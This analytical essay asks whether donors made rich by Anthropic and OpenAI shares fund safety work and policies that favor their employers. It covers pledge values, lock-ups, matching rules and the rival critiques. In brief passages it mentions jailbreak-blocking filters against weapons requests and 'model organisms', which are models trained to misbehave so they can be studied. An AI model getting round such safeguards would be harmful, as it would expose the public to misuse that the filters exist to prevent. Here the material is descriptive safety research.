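# Whether donors enriched by AI company shares favor their employers' approach to AI safety

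## The donors, their shares and what "favoring" would mean

Anthropic and OpenAI are American frontier labs, companies that build some of the most capable AI models in the world. Both pay their staff partly in shares, and as the companies have grown, those shares have made founders, employees and former employees very rich. Many of them have promised to give away much of the money. Some of it will go to AI safety, the research and advocacy meant to keep advanced AI from causing a catastrophe.

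The labs do their own safety research and argue for the policies they prefer. The worry is that donors whose fortunes came from a lab, and who often still work there, may fund more of the research their company already does and advocacy for the policies it already supports. The counterargument is that these donors know the technology better than almost any others, and both points could be true.

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, after a public offering that valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that the leading American AI firms could add at least $37 billion a year to intended giving, a forecast Pollard calls napkin math. In early December 2026 most holders still could not sell or give away the bulk of their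 shares, so anyone following the subject has to distinguish what donors have given from what they have pledged and what others expect them to give.

### Who the donors are

A lab donor is a founder, employee or former employee of a frontier lab who gives away money that came from its shares. Anthropic's seven founders are the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, Chris Olah, Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Tom Brown and Sam McCandlish. Together they held roughly 1.69 billion shares when the company filed for its listing, according to *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026). The other potential donors are the company's some 5,300 employees and the former employees who kept their shares.

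Dario Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive, Daniela Amodei is its president, and most of the employees in the company's donation program still work there. People often describe these donors as funding the ideas of their "former employer", but that fits only those who have left. The difference matters because a current employee has a manager and a career at the lab as well as a stake in it, while a former employee may have only the stake.

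Outside investors are a separate category, even when they are philanthropists. Alphabet and Amazon own large pieces of Anthropic, and nobody expects them to behave like donors. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna are harder to classify. Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, invested early in Anthropic, and the couple formed Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker that has directed more than $8 billion since 2014 to global health, animal welfare, AI safety and the effective altruism community. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to find the ways of giving that do the most good. Pollard reports that a spokesperson for the couple said they had moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally.

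Financial exposure here means how much a donor's own wealth, or the money set aside for giving, rises and falls with the lab's share price. That move removed Moskovitz and Tuna's exposure of the first kind. If the nonprofit still holds the shares, the second kind remains, because its budget grows when Anthropic does well.

The companies also have charitable bodies. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, holds 26% of OpenAI and can appoint its board. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) put the stake at about $130 billion. Anthropic set up its Public Benefit Fund, a company it wholly owns, in October 2026 with 5% of its shares. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) rules out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving. Anthropic also spends corporate money directly, including $40 million in 2026 for Public First Action, a group that campaigns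 for AI safeguards. Headlines about "Anthropic money" tend to combine the company's giving with the private giving of its people, but a gift by the company is poor evidence of what its employees prefer.

### How a share becomes a gift

Employees typically earn their shares in batches, commonly over about four years, and own each batch outright only when it "vests". Until the company lists on an exchange, they may still be unable to sell vested shares. Transfers of private-company shares usually need the company's approval, as SmartAsset's *Anthropic IPO* explains, and Anthropic has warned that unauthorized sales may be void.

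For years, staff turned their shares into cash mainly through sales the company arranged, in which approved buyers paid a set price. OpenAI's staff sold about $6.6 billion of shares this way in the autumn of 2025, and Anthropic ran a staff sale with buyers ready to spend about $6 billion. A donor who sold shares could give away the cash like anyone else.

The other route is to give the shares themselves, usually to a donor-advised fund, which is an account at a charity. The donor puts in money or shares, cannot take them back, and afterwards advises the charity on which organizations should receive grants. Donors choose this route partly for tax reasons. In the United States, a donor can generally deduct the gift at once and avoids capital gains tax on shares that have risen sharply in value. The law sets no minimum that a donor-advised fund must pay out each year, so a donor may deduct a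 gift long before any of it reaches a working charity.

The type of organization that receives the money also matters. Most American charities are 501(c)(3) organizations. Gifts to them are tax-deductible, but they may do only limited lobbying and may not support candidates. A 501(c)(4) organization may lobby freely, but its donors get no deduction. A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. Donor-advised funds sit inside 501(c)(3) charities, so their money cannot go to a super PAC. A donor who wants to fund politics generally has to use money that was never put in the fund.

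A stock market listing makes selling simple in principle, but insiders normally agree to a lock-up, a period in which they may not sell most of their shares. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) sets out Anthropic's terms. The lock-up lasts up to 180 days for most holders, until mid-May 2027, but could end sooner, after the company reports its first-quarter results. It lasts up to 365 days for the co-founders, though some of their shares are eligible for release after about 180 days. For many employees, the lock-up covers gifts as well as sales, so charities expect little before spring.

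The lock-up does not prevent all sales. In *Anthropic Founders' $112 Billion Giving Pledge Isn't Legally Binding, Filings Show*, Faisal (2026) reports that up to 303 million shares could become eligible for sale on December 15 and as many again on January 5, and that each co-founder sold around $280 million of shares in the offering. If that is right, the seven together already have nearly $2 billion in cash, before tax. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has said that one of them will soon make a large gift to Trump Accounts, a government savings program for children. At least for the founders, the lock-up explains why the big gifts have not come, but they can still make smaller ones now.

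OpenAI's staff are at an earlier stage. In October 2026 Olson still described the company's listing as a future event. Employees who took part in OpenAI's share sales have had cash to donate since then. OpenAI's rules on donating the shares themselves are public in much less detail than Anthropic's. A private company normally controls transfers of its stock, so the timing of such gifts depends largely on OpenAI. Most of the figures that follow therefore describe only Anthropic.

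### What Anthropic's people have promised

Dario Amodei made the founders' pledge public in a January 2026 essay, in which he warned of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society" and argued that the rich have an obligation to help. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic's billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth*, described the pledge as covering 80% of the founders' wealth. Anthropic described it a little more narrowly, as 80% of their "personal equity in Anthropic", in its S-1, the document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public.

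The dollar value of the founders' pledge has changed with Anthropic's valuation, without any change in the founders' views. In January Forbes estimated each founder's fortune at $3.7 billion, which made the pledge worth about $21 billion for the seven. In late October Sataua put it at $79 billion, based on the price of Anthropic's latest private funding round. At the listing price of $83 a share, set on November 18, it was worth $112 billion. The stock opened the next day at $111.50, closed at $97.17, fell to $88.91 on Friday and ended Monday, November 23, at $87.64. At that last price the pledge is worth about $118 billion, some $13 billion less than at the first day's close.

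The founders' pledges are not binding. Canelakes reports that Anthropic describes them in its S-1 as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent and leaves the timing, amounts and recipients open. The founders may give through charities, private foundations, donor-advised funds or something else.

Keeping the promise would not loosen the founders' hold on the company either. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) provides for a single special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters and is held by a company the founders own together. A founder who keeps just 2% of the Class A shares they held at the listing still helps decide how that share votes. Although a separate trust can appoint most of the board, a founder could therefore give away nearly everything and go on running a lab whose share price determines how much the recipients get.

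Employees' giving depends on the donation match, in which Anthropic adds its own shares to those an employee gives to charity. For employees who joined by 2024, the company adds three shares for each one they give, on up to half of their equity grant. For later hires, it adds one share for each one they give, on up to a quarter. Canelakes took the two ratios from plan documents filed with the S-1, and the ceilings come from the terms Anthropic advertised to job applicants. The match does not cover the co-founders.

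The matching terms are more generous for early employees. An employee from 2023 with 1,000 shares can give up to 500, and Anthropic adds 1,500, so charity receives 2,000 shares and the employee keeps 500. An employee who joined in 2025 with the same 1,000 shares could give 250, and charity would receive 500 after the match. On these numbers, an early employee's views about AI safety influence four times as many donated shares as a later employee's. Early employees of a start-up also usually receive larger grants, which would widen the gap.

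Anthropic says about half of its staff take part, but that figure doesn't show what fraction of the staff's stock they have pledged. The news site TechCrunch estimated the pledges at about $23 billion and the resulting match at about $53 billion when the stock was near $95. The match is roughly 2.3 times the pledges, which implies that about two thirds of the pledged stock qualifies for the 3-to-1 terms. Weinberg, in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, traced the cost of the match to a non-cash expense in the figures Anthropic showed to prospective investors.

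The table converts the main pools to the same two share prices, using the share counts and estimates that Canelakes and Sataua give.

| Pool of Anthropic shares | At $83 (listing price) | At $87.64 (November 23) | State of the commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-founders' 80% pledge | $112 billion | $118 billion | Voluntary and revocable |
| Employees' pledges | $20 billion | $21 billion | Outside estimate; mostly locked up |
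| Anthropic's match on those pledges | $46 billion | $49 billion | Outside estimate; depends on the employees' gifts |
| Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | $74 billion | Shares contributed; no timetable for grants |

The company controls the Public Benefit Fund, rather than any individual donor. Among the lab donors themselves, seven founders account for more than everyone else and the match combined. If the founders keep their word, an accurate description of what "Anthropic employees" tend to support may still miss where most of the dollars go.

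A charity that receives Anthropic stock gets an interest in the share price but little or no say over the company. Anthropic pays the match in Class N stock, which has no vote. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found that the papers filed with the S-1 also include two irrevocable proxies that give the chief executive the votes of charitable shareholders.

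### What would count as favoring the lab

It is hard to check whether donors "favor their employer's approach" without a definition that can be used to sort a list of grants. Research and policy grants need separate definitions.

Lab-style alignment research is experimental safety work on current models, of the kind the labs do themselves. Two surveys describe what that work covers. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), by Oscar Delaney, Oliver Guest and Zoe Williams, sorted 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024 into nine approaches. It also identified work that the companies had barely touched and had little incentive to take up: the safety of many AI systems interacting, the design of systems that are safe by construction, and "model organisms", which are models deliberately trained to misbehave so that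 researchers can study the fault. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), by Ilan Strauss and colleagues, compared five companies with six universities, using 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from the period up to March 2025. It found that corporate research was increasingly concentrated on alignment and pre-release testing, while attention to problems that appear once people use the models, such as bias, had declined.

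The earlier survey is already partly out of date. Anthropic now regularly publishes work on model organisms, so a grant for them filled a gap in 2023 but would not in 2026. Any sorting of grants has to be based on what the labs were doing when the donor gave.

With that proviso, a grant counts as lab-style if its main product is an experiment on current models, or a method for training, testing or monitoring them, of the sort the labs publish. This includes interpretability, which studies what happens inside a model, evaluations, which measure what a model can do and how it behaves, and methods of training a model to behave well. It excludes mathematical theory, such as attempts to prove things about idealized agents without running a model. It also excludes pause advocacy, meaning campaigns to halt or slow the development of more capable AI, and other grassroots campaigning. Based on the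 evidence from Strauss and colleagues, it mostly excludes research on harms to present-day users too.

The label describes a research method, not whether the researchers are independent. An outside group that tests a lab's models and publishes results that embarrass the lab is still doing lab-style research. But when Anthropic explained the purpose of its new fund, it listed safety and interpretability research among activities that have both a public benefit and "for-profit value", and gave this as the reason for keeping them inside the company. A donor with Anthropic shares who funds interpretability research elsewhere may therefore benefit the public and, to a small degree, Anthropic.

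A policy is lab-friendly if the donor's *own* company supports it or could easily accept it. Companies differ in what they support, so the same grant can be lab-friendly for one donor but not for another. Evidence of a company's position should come from its public statements, filings and own political spending at the time of the gift.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the filing as saying that Anthropic will accept evaluators embedded in the lab, but that any slowing of the frontier must apply across the industry. Mowshowitz also reads the core business plan as using AI to build better AI faster, which Anthropic says it must do or lose to its rivals. On that reading, a campaign for embedded evaluators is lab-friendly for an Anthropic donor, while a campaign for Anthropic to stop on its own clearly is not. A binding slowdown for all companies is harder to classify,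 because Anthropic has named it as a condition for slowing down itself, but it would delay the company's central plan. Such grants are best recorded separately, because counting them as lab-friendly or not would settle by definition a question that is in dispute.

### Resemblance, cause and merit

People arguing about lab donors often wrongly treat three questions as one: whether the giving resembles the lab's agenda, whether owning the shares causes the resemblance, and whether the resemblance is bad.

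Measuring resemblance means comparing the percentage of lab donors' research grants that are lab-style with the percentage for donors who hold no lab shares. If the figure were 70% for both groups, the lab donors' 70% would show very little, since it might only reflect the work that safety researchers of all sorts are offering to do.

Even a large gap would not show that the shares caused it. People who think experiments on frontier models are the best route to safety are especially likely to work at a lab that runs them, and they might have funded the same grants had they been paid entirely in cash. Salary, friendships at work and the wish to stay in good standing could also shape a person's giving. Comparing donor groups can help separate these influences from the effect of shares. Researchers can compare former employees who kept their shares with those who sold, and Anthropic staff with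 OpenAI staff on policies where the two companies disagree. If shares influence giving, donations should vary with the shares donors hold.

Whether it is bad for donors' giving to resemble their employers' approach depends on whether that approach is right and on how much money other donors put into everything else. If interpretability is the most promising work available, donors who learned this on the job and funded more of it have done well, even if their shares rose in value. Otherwise, the money has gone to the wrong place, even if the donors were sincere.

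## The case that lab wealth will favor the labs' agenda

Critics of the coming donations expect the donors' ties to their companies to make their giving resemble the labs' agenda, and think the result will be harmful. Geoffrey Miller, a professor of evolutionary psychology who regards avoiding human extinction as the urgent priority, made one of the fullest versions of this case in the spring of 2026. He wrote it as a long comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, under a post about the expected Anthropic listing.

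### The "Anthropic Model of AI safety"

Miller argued that anyone handing out Anthropic money would face heavy pressure to accept what he called the "Anthropic Model of AI safety". He said it rests on several assumptions. One is that people can align superintelligent AI (make its goals match what humans want), and probably will within a few years with enough talent and money. Another is that building more capable AI helps, because it gives researchers advanced systems to study. A third is that technical research lowers the risk of extinction more than activism, severe regulation, treaties or a moral stigma on the people who build AI.

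Miller thinks these assumptions are badly wrong. If donors hold them, he predicts, they will fund large numbers of researchers to work inside AI companies or alongside them, rather than efforts to build a bipartisan majority in the United States for shutting down work on superintelligence or to warn China's leaders and public. He expects the researchers to avoid making trouble for the industry, and the companies to cite them as evidence that they take safety seriously. People who consider Anthropic as reckless as OpenAI, Google or xAI will, he predicts, be "squeezed out".

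The original poster largely accepted Miller's forecast. She expected the money to go overwhelmingly to technical work, and thought it would be a mistake for the whole field to adopt one company's theory of how to make AI safe. But she still thought alignment research was worth funding, even if nobody can be sure the problem is solvable. So someone can accept Miller's prediction about the grants without agreeing that they will do harm.

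New money for research takes nothing directly from campaigns against AI, so his phrase "squeezed out" also needs an extra step. Suppose safety groups of all kinds receive $200 million a year and pause advocacy gets $10 million of it, or 5%. If lab donors add $1.8 billion, all for research, pause advocacy still has $10 million, but its share falls to 0.5%. The campaigners are worse off only if something else follows, for instance if researchers' salaries draw away people who would have campaigned, or if politicians come to treat the well-funded groups as speaking for AI safety. Both seem plausible to me, but a falling share alone would not establish either.

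Transformer's March 2026 article *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* predicted that money would go to nonprofits that run evaluations feeding into Anthropic's own safety policy, do alignment research or write pragmatic governance frameworks. It named METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute as possible outside reviewers. It predicted little money for PauseAI, Evitable and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which all oppose the race to superintelligence, or for groups that want less regulation, such as the Abundance Institute. The article therefore did not predict that donors would simply fund whatever is good for the AI industry.

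Some of the groups likely to benefit may refuse the money. METR told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major risk decisions, and that it has usually been stricter in practice.

The article also quoted Holly Elmore, who runs the pause advocacy group PauseAI US. She has accused Coefficient Giving of declining to fund her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". She says the refusal came in 2023, when the grantmaker was still called Open Philanthropy, and that its staff gave her reasons that made no sense.

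Elmore's charge is about an outside investor's philanthropy, so it is at most indirect evidence about lab donors. A financial motive is also less likely because the refusal came in 2023, when Anthropic was worth a small fraction of its early 2025 value. Kevin Bass (2026), a hostile critic of Anthropic, puts the Anthropic stake held by Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, at $500 million in early 2025 and more than $7.7 billion some 16 months later. Personal ties were closer. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and now works at the company. But a grantmaker that thought protests would not work would also have turned Elmore down, so the refusal alone is not enough to show which explanation is right.

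### Protecting the share price

The simplest mechanism is that a donor whose wealth depends on Anthropic's share price has a financial reason not to fund a campaign that would lower it. Because of how the donation match is calculated, a pledge to give the shares away may not remove this reason, although many people assume it does.

An early Anthropic employee with $10 million in shares might give half to a donor-advised fund. The 3-to-1 match would bring the fund to $20 million, and she would keep $5 million. If Congress then passed a law that cut the share price by 20%, she would lose $1 million and her fund would lose $4 million. Without the gift, she would have lost $2 million. Giving would halve her personal loss but raise the total Anthropic-dependent wealth she owns or directs from $10 million to $25 million.

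| What the employee does with $10 million in shares | Her loss if the price falls 20% | Her fund's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps all of it | $2 million | No fund |
| Gives half, with the 3-to-1 match | $1 million | $4 million |
| Gives a quarter, with the 1-to-1 match for later hires | $1.5 million | $1 million |
| Gives half with the 3-to-1 match; the fund sells and diversifies before the fall | $1 million | Close to zero |
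| As above, and she sells her own shares too | Close to zero | Close to zero |

Selling the shares and diversifying removes the incentive only if the fund buys assets whose value doesn't rise and fall with that of AI companies, so a portfolio of chipmakers would not work. In December 2026 the lock-up still prevented most employees from selling.

A donor who diversifies may still care about the company's share price, because colleagues with similar charitable aims have not diversified. One Anthropic employee, who has pledged half of their equity, said in an online discussion that their own shares add almost nothing to their reasons for wanting the company to succeed, because such colleagues hold vastly more. At the November 23 price, the founders' pledges, the employees' pledges and the match came to about $188 billion, so a 20% fall would erase nearly $38 billion. Someone who wants those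 colleagues' causes to have more money could count that loss against the law even if they had no shares left.

Whether the potential loss should change a grant depends on what the law achieves. A donor who believes the law would make a catastrophe much less likely has good reason to accept the loss, since the money is meant to prevent catastrophes. Critics worry that a large potential loss makes donors slower to believe that the law would help.

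However, this mechanism is weak for most donors if they are calculating their self-interest, because one grant barely affects the share price. Suppose the employee's fund gives $1 million to a campaign for the law, raising the law's chance of passing by one in 10,000. Her expected loss is $100 and her fund's is $400, which together are unlikely to deter someone willing to give away $1 million.

The seven founders each held an average of about $21 billion in shares at the November 23 price, so the same law would cost a founder about $4.2 billion, roughly $3.4 billion of it from the pledged part. If a founder spent $100 million on the campaign and raised the law's chances by one percentage point, the founder's expected loss would be $42 million, or 42 cents for every dollar given, compared with a twentieth of a cent for the employee. The probabilities are invented, but self-interest does matter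 more when large holdings are combined with large grants, and the founders account for most of the pledged money.

Shares may bias people's work more than their giving. When the philosopher Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in November 2025, he acknowledged in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that his equity created "some ongoing risk of distorting incentives". He said he would try to stay financially comfortable with leaving the company or with its shares losing value. A commenter asked why he was taking equity at all, since his job might one day lead him to conclude that a model was unsafe to train further or release. Such a conclusion could cost the company a great deal. Because a single employee's donation to a pause group could not, the critics' argument about ordinary employees has to rest mostly on motives other than protecting the value of their shares.

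### Loyalty to colleagues

An Anthropic employee who funds a campaign against Anthropic may have to justify the grant to colleagues. Even if the grant has no effect on the share price, the donor might lose friends or a manager's trust. The employee who played down the effect of equity thought the social environment mattered far more, and named a stable high-status job, the fear of hurting people's feelings and the pleasure of being in the know as sources of bias. This is one person's account, and another commenter replied that people often don't notice what influences them. Still, the account is somewhat more credible because the employee had little reason to volunteer their own biases.

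These loyalties extend beyond the company to the effective altruism and AI safety communities. Transformer counted nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in February 2026, more than twice the number from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined. Karnofsky has written that many of Anthropic's employees are "socially integrated into the AI safety community" and could become major donors to the nonprofits that might review the company. Such ties would steer money toward groups the donors know, but some of those groups criticize Anthropic, so its critics could also receive money.

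Loyalty to an employer should weaken when the employer isn't watching, which gives researchers a way to detect it. Donor-advised funds usually allow anonymous grants. If lab donors gave to pause advocacy anonymously but rarely under their own names, social pressure would be a likely reason, because anonymity does not protect the share price. Former employees who kept their shares offer another comparison, because they no longer answer to a manager. If they fund Anthropic's critics much more often than current staff do, workplace pressure explains the difference better than share ownership does, provided they did not leave because they already agreed with the critics.

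### Paying for an attack on one's own work

Many pause advocates say that working at a frontier lab is wrong, and Elmore has called it evil. Lab employees who donate to her group are paying it to tell the public that their work is harmful, and few people in any profession would want to do that.

This reluctance may involve no bias. Someone who has thought hard about whether to work at Anthropic and decided that it makes the world safer has, by the same reasoning, decided that campaigns against working there are mistaken, and so has little reason to fund them. But years at a company, a good salary and a sense of purpose can make it painful to reconsider that decision. A donor in that position may sincerely reject the critics' arguments without ever thinking about the share price. The arithmetic about small grants therefore does not refute the critics' case, because it only rules out a financial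 calculation that most donors were probably never making.

If this is what restrains lab donors, they should object to condemnation more than to slowing down. A petition in 2026 gives that some support. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported in July that Anthropic had joined more than 1,100 employees of rival labs in petitioning the US government to help develop tools to "deliberately pace" frontier AI. Preparing for a possible slowdown of all labs is far short of the shutdown Miller wants, but his forecast is too simple, because Anthropic employees can now easily support some advocacy for slowing AI.

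Advocacy aimed at Anthropic itself remains the harder case. The day before the company's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced that the center had signed a statement accusing Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, has claimed that other groups feared losing funding. A large gift to the center from current Anthropic staff after that date would be strong evidence against this mechanism, while gifts to campaigns for an industry-wide slowdown would be only weak evidence against it.

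### Funding what one knows

The last mechanism is familiarity, which involves no self-interest. A researcher who works on interpretability every day can tell a good interpretability proposal from a bad one, knows who does careful work, and has probably met the applicants, but may not know how to judge a campaign to win over a Senate committee. A donor who funds only familiar work will make grants that closely resemble the lab's research program.

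Unlike the other mechanisms, familiarity would lead donors to neglect unfamiliar work even when it neither threatens a lab's revenue nor criticizes anyone's career. Mathematical theory about idealized agents is an example, since most lab employees don't work on it. If lab donors neglect this theory about as much as they neglect pause advocacy, unfamiliarity would explain both. If they fund the theory generously and avoid only pause advocacy, one of the less innocent mechanisms is probably at work. Familiarity should also lead policy staff to fund more policy work than engineers do, even when both hold the same number of shares.

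Selling their shares and diversifying would remove donors' financial exposure, but donors who fund lab-style alignment research because it is familiar would go on funding it. Outside advisers might broaden the research agenda if their knowledge differs from the donors'. Coefficient Giving has acknowledged that it holds a concentrated share of AI safety funding and has invited other donors to correct its blind spots, but Transformer pointed out that this works only if Anthropic's employees don't hand their decisions back to Coefficient.

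The rules of the donation match also favor the labs' agenda, whatever the donor's motives. The match covers gifts to 501(c)(3) charities, which include most research groups. An early employee who gives $1 million in shares to such a charity can provide it with $4 million. If she funds a 501(c)(4) lobbying group instead, she loses both the match and the tax advantages. Lobbying would have to do more than four times as much good per dollar to be the better use of her shares. A donor can therefore believe that political work is the better cause and still sensibly give most of her shares to research.

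Together, these mechanisms make the critics' forecast about research grants believable. Thousands of donors with similar jobs, friends and tax situations could produce a lopsided field even if each of them acted in good faith. Another critic on the forum used this argument to make predictions that could be proved wrong within five years. One was that money from Anthropic shares would exceed 40% of all funding for AI safety nonprofits, and another was that groups recommending binding limits on frontier AI would grow more slowly than the field as a whole. The second prediction would be stronger evidence if it held among groups of similar size and quality, since weak organizations tend to grow slowly whatever they recommend.

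### The opposite accusation

Other critics say that Anthropic-linked money funds too much alarm about AI, and that this alarm leads to regulation that helps Anthropic. They accuse the company of regulatory capture, in which an industry, or a company within it, comes to control the rules meant to restrain it. In their view, Anthropic wants rules that it can afford to follow and smaller rivals cannot.

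In October 2025, before most of the employees' wealth existed, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). By September 2026 critics had extended this accusation from the company to donors. Crozier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, a Washington Examiner investigation, that allies of Anthropic back organizations that warn about AI.

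Bass had described the mechanism in more detail three days earlier. By his account, Good Ventures holds billions in Anthropic stock and is the main funder of a network that includes METR, which would evaluate Anthropic's models, and the Tarbell Center, which pays for journalists to cover AI. When Anthropic grows, the foundation can spend more on warnings and evaluators. The warnings create demand for regulation, the evaluators supply it, and the people behind both have a financial stake in Anthropic's survival. Warnings would then increase with Anthropic's share price, whatever the real danger.

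Such a loop is possible if the foundation still holds the stock, but Bass's claim that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll" goes well beyond that. By his own account, the money comes from a foundation with Anthropic shares, and METR refuses money from AI companies. Tarbell's director told the Washington Examiner, for its article *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*, that Tarbell keeps strict editorial independence from donors. Tarbell also publishes Transformer, whose primary funder is Coefficient Giving, so Transformer's reporting on these donors comes from inside the network Bass describes.

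The largest figure cited for this accusation is also the least reliable. Bull Moose Project's *The $43 Billion Machine* describes a network of front groups and captive think tanks with Moskovitz at the center. According to a New York Post story quoted in *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, the total consists of $5.9 billion already spent and $37.8 billion "publicly pledged". The second figure exactly matches Transformer's estimate of what the Anthropic founders' pledges were worth in February. If that is its source, about 86% of the total is money that the founders have not yet given, may legally keep, and have not promised to AI safety rather than to other causes, such as bed nets.

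The economic argument is stronger than the accounting. James Andrew Lewis, a former US diplomat, told Earle (2026), in *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*, that a company benefits from regulation "because it hinders your competitors". Joe Lonsdale, an Anthropic investor, similarly warned in September that the safety rules Anthropic and OpenAI favor could leave a few firms in control of the market and of policy, according to Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* (2026). His investment would gain from that outcome, which makes his warning more credible, although he also backs start-ups that the rules might hurt.

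Anthropic's own policy requests sometimes suit its business. When it explained its donation to Public First Action, the company called for tighter export controls on advanced chips and for curbs on distillation, the training of one model on a stronger model's outputs. Both would hold back Chinese competitors. Its positions on state laws are harder to interpret. Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, notes that the company opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024 and later endorsed the much weaker SB 53. Anthropic may have wanted rules it could comfortably meet, or it may have sincerely thought SB 1047 was badly drafted. If it had wanted to place the heaviest possible burden on its rivals, it would have preferred SB 1047.

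### Alexander's reply

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, rejected the capture story and similar theories in October. His main argument is that experts with no stake in the companies are as worried as those with one. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties. More than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control, and 72% wanted more priority for safety research. He also cites Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three pioneers who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning. Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about the danger. The third, Yann LeCun, runs an AI company and says he isn't worried.

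Alexander also points to people who risked or gave up money to speak out. Daniel Kokotajlo risked about $2 million in equity when he left OpenAI and refused to sign an agreement not to criticize it, and Jacob Coxon probably gave up millions when he quit Anthropic in September 2026. People using warnings to raise the share price would be unlikely to make those choices. Alexander also argues that the companies' leaders voiced the same fears before they had companies, and that the warnings would be "incredibly dumb" as corporate plots. The statement against Anthropic just before its listing illustrates the last point, since a public frightened of AI may turn against the company that helped frighten it.

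The survey is good evidence against the view that the companies invented the fear. It is a weaker answer to Bass, whose claim is partly about how much publicity the fear gets. Independent researchers can be sincerely worried even if funding linked to Anthropic determines which of them have a press office. A survey of what researchers believe doesn't show who pays to publicize those beliefs, so resolving that part of the dispute requires examining the grants.

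### What each accusation predicts

Miller and Bass both assume that donors serve Anthropic's interests, but they disagree about what those interests are. Miller assumes that Anthropic gains when the public feels reassured, while Bass assumes that it gains when the public feels afraid, so their accusations lead to different expectations about where the money will go.

| Kind of grant | If donors promote the lab's research and reassure the public | If donors pay for alarm to bring helpful regulation |
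|---|---|---|
| Interpretability and training methods | Large | Small, since it alarms nobody |
| Outside evaluators | Large | Large, since regulation would need them |
| Journalism and public warnings about extinction | Small | Large |
| Costly rules that also bind small developers | Only where the lab already supports them | Large |
| Campaigns to halt all frontier development | Close to none | Close to none, if they might succeed |
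| Critics of the donor's own lab | Close to none | Close to none |

Grants to evaluators and a lack of money for PauseAI are poor evidence in this dispute because both sides expect them. Public warnings and the details of the rules that donors support are more useful. A donor seeking to burden rivals would want the rules to cover small developers, so steady support for laws that exempt them would count against the capture argument.

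Tarbell, which Bass treats as a central part of the alarm machine, does not currently accept personal donations from employees of frontier AI companies. Unless that policy changes, Anthropic's staff cannot openly donate to Tarbell, so researchers cannot use a lack of such donations to test what the staff want to fund.

Donors who paid for both interpretability research and loud public warnings would fit neither accusation well. They would look more like people who think AI is dangerous and are trying several ways to make it safer, although their shares might still affect which approaches they don't fund.

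## The case that closeness to the labs makes for better giving

Defenders of lab donors start by arguing that the closeness that worries critics also helps these donors judge what to fund. Someone who trains or tests frontier models has seen which failures occur in practice and knows what a company could build into its products. They have probably also worked with some of the outside groups that will ask for money, and know which ones are careful. A donor without that background has to rely on published papers and other people's recommendations.

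### What an insider can see

Holden Karnofsky led the rewriting of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for handling dangerous models. His *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), published when the new version came out in February, describes an earlier effort to make the models resist jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. Anthropic was worried about people seeking help with chemical or biological weapons. Researchers built filters to block such requests, but engineers also had to fit the filters into the systems that serve customers and keep them cheap to run. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked and decide who should get an exemption.

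A research proposal would normally report how many attacks a filter stops. If one filter stops 99% of attacks but doubles the cost of running the model, and another stops 95% and costs almost nothing, a donor who has only read the proposals might well choose the 99% filter, while a donor who has worked on such a system would suspect that no company will use it at that cost.

But insiders make mistakes about their own field, and Karnofsky's post describes a big one. Anthropic's old policy implied that once its models became capable enough, it would have to protect them from theft by state-backed hackers. Karnofsky sees no plausible way to do that in time without pausing development or something close to it. He had helped design this kind of policy in 2023, before he joined Anthropic, and assumed that companies knew better than he did what was achievable and would push back on the rest. One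 commenter, who claims only an amateur's background in computer security, replied that they had repeatedly told Anthropic employees the goal was out of reach, and that the employees told them to defer to the company's security expert. If that account is accurate, an outsider saw the problem before insiders who were better placed to see it.

Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher and severe critic of effective altruism, makes a narrower argument for insiders. He told Transformer that he would be "very enthusiastic" about newly rich Anthropic employees using their money to improve their own industry, because they work in it every day and know it better than anyone. In the same article, Kat Rosqueta, who directs a center on philanthropy at the University of Pennsylvania, warned of an "ignorance gap". She said that people who have worked hard in one area of technology have had little time to understand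 the problems their communities face. Both could be right, since a lab employee who judges AI safety grants well may still judge malaria grants poorly.

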